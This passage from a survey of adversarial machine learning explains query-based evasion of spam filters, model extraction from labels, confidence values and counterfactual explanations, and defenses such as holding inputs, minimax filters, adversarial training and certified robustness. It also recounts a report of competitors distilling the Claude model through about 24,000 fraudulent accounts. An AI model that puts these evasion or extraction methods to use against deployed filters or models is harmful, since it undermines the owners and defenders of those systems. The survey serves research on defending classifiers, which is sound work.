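The attacker doesn't need this knowledge if his only aim is to make as few changes as possible. He starts with the legitimate message that passes and treats each difference from his ideal spam as a change. He undoes any change the message doesn't need in order to pass, and replaces two changes with a single new one whenever the result still passes. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

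To see why, suppose the smallest disguise has four changes and the algorithm has stopped at nine. Let $R$ be the total reduction in score that the spam needs to pass. The best of the four changes must provide at least $R/4$. Removing any of the algorithm's nine changes would get the message blocked, so any eight of them provide less than $R$, and the weakest two together provide less than $R/4$. Replacing those two with the best of the four would still let the message pass, so the algorithm should not have stopped. If the two disguises share some changes, a similar argument applies to the rest.

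### The test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested this algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, both of which are methods of fitting a linear classifier. Both filters had a strict threshold that blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random ones. Each row of the table summarizes 1,000 runs, excluding those that failed at the start.

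| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
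| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median number of words the attacker changed was within 17 percent of the minimum in every setting, and the worst result was 50 percent above it, within the guaranteed factor of two. The maximum entropy filter had more words with large weights, so the attacker needed fewer changes to get past it. Hiding the full list of features gave little protection, because the attacker did nearly as well with 1,000 random words as with the dictionary.

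In 16.3 percent of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent of those against maximum entropy, the simulated attacker failed to find a pair of messages that differed in one feature and received different labels. It could change only words in the body of a message, and other features sometimes decided the label. Lowd and Meek thought that starting from another pair of messages would probably solve this problem, but the table does not include those cases.

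The number of queries is the larger obstacle. Even 9,000 test messages for one piece of spam is a lot if the provider limits how many messages an account can receive. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze and expected that knowledge of email would greatly reduce the number of queries. They left open whether anything an attacker learned about a filter would still be useful after the provider retrained it.

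### Evasion without a map of the boundary

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker reconstructs the classifier and then works out his best input. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that he can skip the reconstruction. The results cover any classifier whose flagged inputs or passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These classifiers include both linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere of normal behavior.

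Suppose the set of flagged inputs is convex and the attacker can change two features, with the same cost per unit of change. The inputs with cost exactly $C$ form a diamond around his ideal input, and each of its four corners changes only one feature. He queries the corners. If the classifier flags all four, convexity implies that it flags everything in the diamond, so any input that gets through must cost more than $C$. If at least one corner passes, he can get through at a cost of $C$ or less. He then tries a cost between the known limits and repeats.

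With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners. If the desired precision requires $L$ halvings, Nelson and colleagues' best algorithm uses on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, compared with $L \cdot D$ for the 2005 method. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of $D$ and $L$. If the passing set is convex, the attacker needs a randomized search whose number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$, which is polynomial but comes to about ten billion queries for 100 features.

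Mapping the boundary of an arbitrary convex set can take exponentially many queries in $D$, so these classifiers are much easier to evade than to copy. The reverse is true of the filter that passes only two messages.

These results depend on how the attacker's costs add up. Suppose his cost is the straight-line distance from his ideal input instead of the sum of the changes. Nelson and colleagues prove that when the flagged set is convex, getting within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum can take at least

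$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $10^{37}$. The same classifier may thus be easy for one attacker to evade at close to minimum cost and practically impossible for another, although the two differ only in their preferences. The defender should not rely on this too much. The diamond search would still get the second attacker within a factor of 10 of his minimum, which may be good enough for him. The bound also describes the worst convex set. A linear classifier offers no such protection, since an attacker who has learned its weights can minimize any cost he likes.

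All these attackers can submit any combination of features to a classifier that never changes. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real query has to be an actual email, and that it is generally difficult to construct one with a chosen set of features. Limiting the number of queries also helps the defender. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on how many queries an attacker needs, based on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, which measures how unpredictable the boundary is. As the number of queries grows without limit, the attacker approaches full knowledge of the classifier.

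Vorobeychik and Li prove a more general result about copying. If a defender can efficiently learn the best classifier of some type from data, an attacker can efficiently copy that classifier from its labels. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because some rule of the defender's chosen type fits the labels he collects perfectly, while real mail may not fit any such rule. However, the theorem guarantees accuracy only on inputs like those the attacker trained the copy on. His disguised spam may be quite different, so the copy may misclassify it.

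### Copying models for their own sake

Some attackers want the copy itself, for example to avoid the cost of training a model. Reconstructing a model's parameters or behavior from its outputs is called model extraction. As the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services returned enough information to extract linear models and decision trees efficiently. Many of these services returned confidence values along with labels. For a logistic regression with $n$ features, each exact confidence value gives one equation in $n+1$ unknowns, so $n+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole model.

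Explanations can reveal even more. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies how many such answers expose a linear model, a type that banks often use because regulators value transparency. If "smallest" means the shortest straight-line distance, one answer is enough. Suppose an applicant with features (1, 1) learns that the nearest accepted point is (3, 2). The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary is perpendicular to (2, 1) and passes through (3, 2), which makes it the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 8$.

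If the bank instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the nearest accepted point is (3.5, 1). This shows that the first feature has more weight than the second, but not how much more. Otto and colleagues prove that with distances of this kind, $p+1$ counterfactuals are enough to recover a model with $p$ features. They conclude that the choice of distance significantly affects the model's security.

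That choice protects the bank's classifier from being copied, but does little against an applicant who wants to game the decision. If changing either feature by one unit is equally hard for him, (3.5, 1) is the input he is looking for, and he gets this solution to Lowd and Meek's problem from the bank in a single query.

Neural networks are harder to extract exactly, especially from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues presented a polynomial-time method at Eurocrypt 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo found that it can fail (*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, 2025). Attacks of this type can recover a neuron's parameters from inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. A single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and finding an input that switches it becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ito and colleagues propose avoiding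 this problem by using information from several layers. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removes a different bottleneck and speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude. Its tests used fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the target can train one on the target's answers. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three competing laboratories, which used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic responded by looking for telltale patterns in its traffic. Such monitoring works best if the attacker's queries look unusual. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defense built from an ensemble of distilled models, analyzes the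 case where the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as everyone else's. Even if queries are restricted, a model can leak information through the hardware or software that runs it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also covers these side channels.

### When the classifier declines to answer

A classifier can also withhold some of its answers. A bank's fraud filter, for instance, may accept a payment, reject it, or hold it for review. Gaikwad asks which inputs a defender should hold if it can hold only a fixed share of ordinary traffic, and compares two kinds of attacker. A gaming attacker knows the classifier and wants it to accept an input close to the boundary, while a learning attacker wants to reconstruct a classifier it doesn't know.

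In Gaikwad's example, the filter gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is below a secret threshold $b$. The bank can hold 30 percent of payments, either chosen at random or those with scores closest to the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary scores are spread evenly and $b$ is 0.6. Holding the closest 30 percent then means holding every payment that scores between 0.45 and 0.75.

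A fraudster who knows the threshold submits a payment with a score of 0.59. If the bank holds payments at random, it accepts this one 70 percent of the time, and he has a 91 percent chance of at least one success in two attempts. If the bank holds payments near the threshold, he never succeeds with that score and needs one of 0.45 or less.

Now suppose the attacker knows which policy the bank uses but doesn't know the threshold. He submits a payment with a score of 0.5. If the bank holds payments near the threshold, it holds this one, and he learns that $b$ lies between 0.35 and 0.65. If the bank holds payments at random, he learns nothing from a hold, and from an acceptance he learns only that $b$ is above 0.5. He needs at most two queries to narrow the threshold to a range 0.3 wide under the first policy, and an average of 2.9 under the second.

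This advantage is small, and Gaikwad's claim is about a much larger one. Under random holds, an attacker whose queries are a random sample of ordinary payments needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries to locate the threshold to within $\varepsilon$, or about 1,000 for a precision of 0.001. But as Gaikwad acknowledges, an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers can halve the range each time using accept and reject alone. He reaches the same precision with ten answers, which takes about 14 queries if the bank holds 30 percent at random. So with one feature, the larger advantage disappears when the attacker can choose his queries.

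Gaikwad argues that it reappears for some richer classifiers. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the share of traffic that the defender holds, and let $d$ be the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of the given type can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, $d$ is the number of features plus one. The numbers of queries needed to copy the classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ are, according to Gaikwad's theorems,

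$$\text{random holds: } \tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{d\,\theta\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\bar\alpha}\right) \qquad \text{holds near the boundary: } \Theta\big(d\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to", and the tilde means that some slower-growing factors are left out. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how slowly labels rule out possible boundaries, and ranges from 1 to $1/\varepsilon$. When $\theta$ is $1/\varepsilon$, random holds force the attacker to make about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many queries. For linear classifiers and bell-shaped data, $\theta$ stays bounded and the two rates are about the same.

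The second rate holds under two conditions. Along certain lines through the input space, the label must change in only one direction, as it does for linear classifiers. The zone in which the defender holds inputs must also be no wider than roughly the precision the attacker wants. In the fraud example, the zone is far too wide for a precision of 0.001. The bank would hold every payment the attacker submits near the threshold, and he would learn little more than that the threshold is somewhere nearby. Gaikwad notes that the attacker might still find the exact score at which the bank starts holding payments and work out the threshold from that, but not if the edge of the zone is blurred. A wide zone with a blurred edge can therefore hinder both kinds of attacker.

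The proofs don't establish the large gap for attackers who can choose their queries freely. The lower bound for random holds uses $d$ special inputs that are rare in ordinary traffic, and assumes that the attacker's queries hit them just as rarely. An attacker who knows where those inputs are could submit them directly. The fast search that gives the second rate also doesn't need any information from the holds, because the condition on labels lets ordinary answers halve the range. Under random holds, the attacker would only have to repeat the unanswered queries. If the defender holds 30 percent, the search would take about 1.4 times as many queries, far less than a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

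The experiments don't settle the matter either. Gaikwad trained logistic regressions on seven tasks and had an attacker copy them from random queries. To reach an error of 2 percent, the attacker needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries when each answer included a counterfactual than when it gave only a label. On an income-prediction task with 200 queries, his error was 1.8 percent with counterfactuals and 9.5 percent without, while a published method that chooses its queries got 5.3 percent using labels alone. But a counterfactual is much more informative than a hold, as Gaikwad recognizes. Otto and colleagues' result implies that a single counterfactual would have revealed everything here, because these were straight-line counterfactuals for linear models.

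Another experiment tested attackers who knew the boundary. They always succeeded when the defender held 30 percent of inputs at random and never succeeded when it held the inputs in a zone around the boundary. The second result follows from the setup, because the defender held every input that would have counted as a success. The zone also covered 90 percent of the inputs in the test pool, so a bank using this defense would send most honest payments to review.

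What a defender should reveal can still depend on the attacker's goal. A bank that mainly faces fraudsters who know its threshold should hold payments near it. A bank that is more worried about rivals copying its filter has some reason to hold payments at random, at least if a rough copy would be useful to them. To choose between these policies, the bank needs to know which kind of attacker it faces, but not how much a successful fraud is worth to him. It also needs to know what the attacker has already learned, since a fraudster who doesn't know the threshold has to find it before he can exploit it.

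## Worst-case defense: leaving the attacker's goals out

A bank that can't tell what its attackers want can still write a threat model, which states what an attacker can do and know but may leave out his goals. The bank then prepares for the worst attack the model allows. This is the minimax strategy, which did poorly in the reviewer game of the first section but looks better when mistakes about the attacker are likely and harmful.

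### The case for a threat model alone

Suppose a defender can use either of two filtering rules, L and R, and an attacker can use either of two attacks. The table shows the defender's loss.

| Defender's choice | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule L | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Rule R | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| L with probability 0.2, otherwise R | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If the defender must pick a single rule, the minimax choice is R, which limits its loss to 6. The defender can lower this worst-case loss by randomizing. If it uses L with probability $p$, it expects to lose $6 - 4p$ to attack 1 and $4 + 6p$ to attack 2. Both equal 5.2 at $p = 0.2$, and any other value of $p$ makes one of them larger. Randomizing this way helps only if the attacker can't see which rule the defender has drawn. An attacker who could see it would inflict a loss of 10 against L and 6 against R, for an average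 of 6.8, and the defender would do better to use R every time.

These calculations don't use the attacker's payoffs, so the defender expects to lose at most 5.2 whether the attacker wants money, wants to embarrass the company, or picks his attacks by mistake. If the game is zero-sum, the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and the defender can't expect to lose less than 5.2. The attacker can choose attack 1 with probability 0.6, and the defender then loses 5.2 on average under either rule.

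Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker prefers attack 1, perhaps because it benefits him more under either rule. The defender then picks L and loses 2 if it is right, but 10 if the attacker uses attack 2. If attack 1 has probability $q$, the expected loss is $10 - 8q$ under L and $4 + 2q$ under R, so L is better only if $q$ exceeds 0.6. L also beats the random mix only above this threshold, because all three options have an expected loss of 5.2 when $q$ is 0.6.

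Defenders often struggle to be sure what attackers want, because attackers conceal their goals and one filter may face many attackers who want different things. In the one-point game of Bishop and colleagues, the insurer that misjudged what its customers wanted did worse than a learner that ignored manipulation. It is sometimes easier to establish what attackers can do. A bank, for example, knows which fields of a payment record a customer can edit and how many payments an account can make in a day.

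*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compares its defense of image classifiers to cryptography. Cryptographers design codes to withstand anyone with limited computing power, whatever that person hopes to read. The paper's defense similarly specifies the changes an attacker can make and the kind of search he can run.

### Deleted words

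Globerson and Roweis's *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006) applied the minimax idea to spam two years after the first adversarial classification game. In their model, an opponent can delete up to $K$ features from each message by setting them to zero. The learner chooses the linear classifier that performs best after the most harmful deletions.

Finding those deletions is easy. A word that is present contributes its weight to the spam score, so the worst $K$ deletions from a spam message are the $K$ words that contribute most. If $s_K$ is the total contribution of the $K$ features that most support the correct label $y$, the worst-case hinge loss is

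$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,(w\cdot x) + s_K\big)$$

Suppose a spam message contains three suspicious words. One filter gives them weights of 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives each a weight of 2. Both score the message at 6. If the spammer deletes one word, the first score can fall to 1, but the second falls only to 4. The minimax learner therefore avoids depending on a few words, however informative they were in the training mail.

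The problem is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver finds the best weights. It is much larger than an ordinary SVM's because it has variables for every combination of message and word. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 words, it has about a million variables instead of 2,000.

Globerson and Roweis trained both methods on just 50 emails at a time. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, their method made fewer errors than the SVM even when nobody deleted any features. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better as long as no more than about 20 of the 185 features were missing. With more missing, both filters did no better than one that labels all mail legitimate.

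They wanted to assume nothing about how features disappear, but they still had to set a limit, $K$, on how many. With no limit, the opponent could delete the entire message. They chose $K$ by trying several values on a validation sample with as many features deleted as the test sample, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have. In their image tests the deletions were random, so assuming the worst case was too pessimistic. With 50 pixels deleted from pictures of handwritten 4s and 7s, the best classifier was one trained for the worst-case deletion of 25.

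### Adversarial training

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture, and researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist them by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $x$ a picture, $y$ its label and $L$ the loss. The set $S$ contains every change $\delta$ the attacker is allowed to make. If the loss is small even for the worst change in $S$, no allowed change can fool the network, regardless of who makes it or why.

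The worst change is hard to find. Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly alters the pixels a little in the direction that most increases the loss and moves the picture back inside the limits whenever it strays outside. They then trained the network to label the altered pictures correctly. PGD may stop at a change that is worse than similar changes but not the worst overall. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on the same picture, it stopped at many different changes, but nearly all were about equally harmful. They took this as evidence that no attack that uses gradients would find anything much worse. Successful training is therefore good evidence that a network is robust, but not proof.

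Mądry and colleagues reached 89 percent accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Progress on CIFAR-10 has since been slow. The usual test lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 71 to 74 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best result of 75.28 percent.

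Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so a user whom nobody attacks gets lower accuracy and no benefit. The network with the 75.28 percent score labels 93.6 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent. Some of this gap reflects the choice of architecture. For the 41 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points.

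Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to predict how much more computing power would help. They estimated that matching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent. People did no better on the altered pictures, because in about a tenth of them the attack had changed the content. The benchmark would still count "horse" as correct for one picture that most people would no longer call a horse. The usual set $S$ is therefore too large for some pictures, even though its limit on each pixel looks tiny.

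### Certified robustness

A certificate replaces the search for bad changes with a proof that none exists within some distance of a given input. One method bounds how fast the classifier's score can change. If moving the input by one unit never changes the score by more than 2, an input with a score of 3 will keep its label under any change smaller than 1.5. The bound of 2 is called a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the bounds for a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but the product is often so large that the certified distance is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose bounds are exact or nearly exact.

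The other main method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. A small change to the input can shift the votes only slightly, so a large majority can't be overturned. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets at least a share $p_1$ of the votes, and every other label gets at most $p_2$, then the label is safe within a distance of

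$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90 and 10 percent, $r$ is about 0.64. The defender estimates the shares from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Smoothing works with almost any classifier, but it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the certified distance in a single pass, with nearly the same results. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the Lipschitz method to networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best network labels 57.0 percent of test pictures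 correctly and can certify 41.2 percent as both correct and safe within a distance of 36/255. For a version trained for a distance of 1, the figures are 41.0 and 22.4 percent.

A certified label can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that always gives the same answer would get a certificate for every input. A picture that an attacker has already altered can get one too, and the certified distance is then its distance from getting a different label, possibly the correct one. The published percentages avoid this problem because researchers know the true labels of their test pictures, but a bank doesn't know the true label of a new payment.

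### How the choice of attacks brings goals back in

These defenses give no guarantee against an attack outside the assumed set. For example, the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' model added innocent words, and a filter prepared only for deletions has no guarantee against even one added word.

Two sets that look alike can also differ greatly. The CIFAR-10 attacks limit the largest change to any one color value, while most certificates limit the straight-line distance between two pictures. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for converting between them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so a certificate for a distance of 108/255 guarantees safety against changes to every value of at most

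$$\frac{108}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 1.9$$

on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 8 in the usual attack. Hu and colleagues certify 55.8 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures at that distance, but this figure can't be compared with the 75.28 percent from adversarial training.

The defender must therefore choose the set carefully, which usually requires some idea of the attacker's goals and payoffs. In the 2004 spam game, a delivered message was worth 20 to the spammer, and each added word reduced his payoff by 1. A minimax defender might prepare for up to 20 added words without mentioning payoffs, but that limit is derived from them. If a delivery were worth 50, the spammer would add more words and the guarantee would no longer cover him. A limit based on what he is able to do would be safer than one based on what he finds worthwhile, but nothing prevents a spammer from adding 500 words.

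The limit on image changes likewise assumes that the attacker wants people not to notice them. Someone who only wants a car to misread a road sign might cover it with stickers. Cullen and colleagues say that the certified distance can stand in for both the attacker's cost and the risk of detection, but they acknowledge that this fails for rotations. Turning a picture slightly is easy and inconspicuous, yet it changes many pixels.

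A defender that tries to avoid such assumptions by enlarging the set of attacks it considers will prepare for attacks that nobody wants to make. The opponent in Globerson and Roweis's model deletes words from legitimate mail as well as spam, so their filter guards against someone who removes reassuring words from a customer's email to get it blocked. A spammer would gain nothing from this. Leaving that case out would make the filter less pessimistic, but it would require assuming that attackers want spam delivered. Brückner and Scheffer warn that minimax strategies are often too pessimistic for this reason, and their own worst-case filter performed clearly worse than one that modeled senders who only want their mail to arrive.

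A guarantee may also understate how well a defense works. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that, in tests, a smoothed classifier withstood attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the measured rate counts only inputs the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. The attackers had also designed their inputs against a different model, and a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

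### When training uses the wrong attack

Adversarial training can prepare for the wrong attack even if the defender has chosen the right set of allowed changes. The attacker in the formula tries to cause errors, but a slight change to a picture usually leaves the number of errors the same, so PGD has no slope to follow. The training procedure therefore has the attacker maximize cross-entropy, a smooth loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right label.

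Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that substituting cross-entropy for the classification error suits the learner but not the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so a learner that lowers it also limits the error. But an attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can pass over a change that causes an error and choose one that doesn't. Suppose a picture has ten possible labels and the attacker can make one of two changes. After the first, the network gives the right label a probability of 11 percent, one wrong label 9 percent, and the other eight 10 percent each. The network still picks the right label, although the cross-entropy is 2.21. After the second, the network gives the right label 49 percent and a wrong one 51 percent. It now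 picks the wrong label, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

Robey and colleagues also work through a small example in which this happens, using a classifier with two features and three classes, whose scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, which scores 1 while the other two score 0. The attacker may move the input a distance of 0.8. To maximize cross-entropy, he moves it to (0, −0.2), which lowers the first class's score to 0.2 but leaves the other two at 0. If he instead moves it diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), the first class's score falls only to 0.43, but the third class's rises to 0.57, making it the highest.

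Their remedy gives the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label, he looks for the change that maximizes its margin, which is its score minus the score of the right label. He then keeps the change with the largest margin. A positive margin means an error, and if the largest possible margin is negative, no allowed change can cause one. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy on the altered pictures, so the two players now optimize different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum.

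The tests on CIFAR-10 show a limited benefit. Networks trained with PGD often become less robust if training continues too long. In one comparison, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.9 percent at its best to 39.5 percent at the end of training, while with the new method it fell only from 45.2 to 45.0 percent. But a network trained with PGD is at least as robust if training stops at the right time, and PGD training is faster because the new method must attack every wrong label separately.

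The new attack is also useful for testing. On nine leading robust networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast. The estimates from an existing attack that also aims at particular wrong labels were just as close, so testers could already avoid much of the problem.

Despite the paper's title, Robey and colleagues' attacker still wants exactly what the learner wants to avoid. They use separate objectives because these give a better way to compute the solution to that zero-sum contest. Their method doesn't address attackers with goals of their own, such as a spammer who cares about sales rather than the filter's error rate.

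### Guaranteed and optimal defenses

A guaranteed defense limits the loss from every attack in the threat model, while an optimal defense minimizes the loss against the attacker the defender actually faces. In a zero-sum game with perfect play, the minimax strategy is both, but otherwise the two defenses can differ greatly. The random mix of L and R guarantees a loss of no more than 5.2. That guarantee still holds against someone who always uses attack 1, but the optimal defense against them is L, which loses 2, or 3.2 less than the mix.

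To get that 3.2 back, the defender has to predict which attack is coming. He can base the prediction on the attacker's goals or on the attacker's past behavior.

The defender can also accept a weaker guarantee. Raising the probability of L by 0.1 lowers the expected loss by 0.4 against attack 1 and raises it by 0.6 against attack 2. A defender that is fairly confident of attack 1 but can't accept an expected loss above 7 could use L half the time. Its expected loss would then be 4 against attack 1 and 7 against attack 2.

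## Estimating the attacker's goals, and the price of error

To predict an attack from the attacker's goals, a defender has to solve the attacker's decision problem. In the example with rules L and R, acting on such a prediction was worthwhile only if the defender was more than 60 percent sure of it. How sure a defender can be depends on what goes into that problem and on how much harm a wrong guess does.

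### What goes into a prediction

How many innocent words a spammer adds to a message depends on which changes he can make and what he loses by making each one. It also depends on his payoffs, which are what he gains if the message is delivered and loses if it is blocked. He acts on his beliefs about how likely the filter is to block each version, and these may be wrong. His rationality determines how reliably he picks the version that serves him best.

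A defender can't easily tell a spammer's gains, losses and beliefs apart by watching him. Suppose he never adds more than nine words to a message. He may gain 10 from each delivery and lose 1 for each added word, or gain 20 and lose 2. Or he may gain 20 and lose only 1, but believe that the filter blocks half of his disguised mail. A filter prepared for nine added words works equally well against all three spammers. But if a new filter makes a fifteen-word disguise necessary, the first two will give up, while the third will carry on once he learns that his disguises always get through. The defender therefore needs to know which spammer it faces mainly when it plans to change its filter.

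### A probability for each kind of attacker

One way to handle this uncertainty is to assign a probability to each possible attacker. In a Bayesian game, a player may have private information, such as its own payoffs, and the other players have a prior, a probability distribution over what that information might be. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a learner that predicts a number from data an adversary can alter. The learner has a prior over the parameters of the adversary's goal, and the paper gives conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same class of games, which reduce to ordinary Nash games if the learner has no uncertainty.

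The one-point game from the discussion of Stackelberg models shows how much a prior can change the learner's choice. The true value was 1, and the attacker wanted a prediction of either 0 or 2. A learner certain that the target is 0 picks a weight of 2, and its squared error is 0 if the target is 0 and 1 if the target is 2. The naive weight of 1 has an error of 0.04 in both cases. If the learner considers the two targets equally likely, its best weight is about 0.92, close to the naive choice. Even if it is 90 percent sure that the target is 0, its best weight is only about 1.2. A weight of 2 has a lower expected error than the naive weight only if the learner is more than 96 percent sure that the target is 0.

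A Bayesian equilibrium still requires the attacker to know the learner's prior and respond to it correctly. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in 2009, drops this requirement. The defender maximizes its own expected utility and treats the attacker's choice as a random event whose probabilities it must estimate.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues applied this idea to the 2004 spam game. Their filter draws an imaginary spammer at random, with a gain from delivery, a loss from being blocked, a cost per word, a taste for risk, and a belief about how likely the filter is to block each version. It works out that spammer's best disguise for a message $x$, then repeats the exercise with new draws. The share of draws in which he turns $x$ into $x'$ becomes the probability $p(x\to x')$. The filter blocks $x'$ if

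$$\sum_x p(x\to x')\,P(x\mid +) > t(x')$$

where $t(x')$ is the probability of $x'$ among innocent mail, adjusted for how common spam is and how much harm each kind of error does. Dalvi and colleagues' filter is the special case in which every $p$ is 0 or 1.

This change repairs a flaw in the 2004 filter. In the running example, the original message $x$ had a probability of 0.050 among spam and about 0.0025 among innocent mail, and the disguised version $x'$ had a probability of 0.010 among innocent mail. The 2004 filter assumed that the spammer would always disguise $x$, so it delivered $x$. Suppose instead that he disguises it in only 70 percent of the draws. The probability of $x'$ among spam is then at least 0.7 × 0.050 = 0.035, which exceeds 0.010, and the probability of $x$ among spam is 0.3 × 0.050 = 0.015, which exceeds 0.0025. The revised filter therefore blocks both, and it would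 keep blocking $x$ as long as it assigned a probability of more than 5 percent to the spammer sending $x$ unaltered.

The spammer's beliefs are the hardest part to model. His estimate of his chance of being blocked depends on what he thinks the defender expects him to do, which depends on what he thinks the defender thinks he believes, and so on. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a vague prior there. In their experiment, they stopped almost at once and centered the spammer's belief on the filter's estimate of the probability that a message is spam.

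Their filter kept its accuracy when the simulated spammer's beliefs departed from that guess, but the experiment gave the filter a much more accurate estimate of the spammer's payoffs. The spammer gained 5 from a delivery, and the filter's prior for this gain had a mean of exactly 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A real defender would rarely know a spammer's profit to within a few percent.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the filter must simulate the spammer for every message that might have been the original. If the spammer adds at most one word and the filter uses 1,000 draws per possible original, a message that contains 20 of the filter's words has 21 possible originals and needs 21,000 simulated decisions. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling the possible originals and stopping once the answer is clear. *Contributions to Large Scale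 Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) moves the attacker model into the training phase for applications where simulating the attacker for every input would be too slow.

### A set of plausible costs

A defender who can't justify any particular prior may still be able to give a range of possibilities. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a learner that knows only a set of plausible manipulation costs and has to commit to one classifier. Most earlier work on unknown costs let the learner deploy a series of classifiers and watch how people responded, but a financial regulator, for example, may get only one try.

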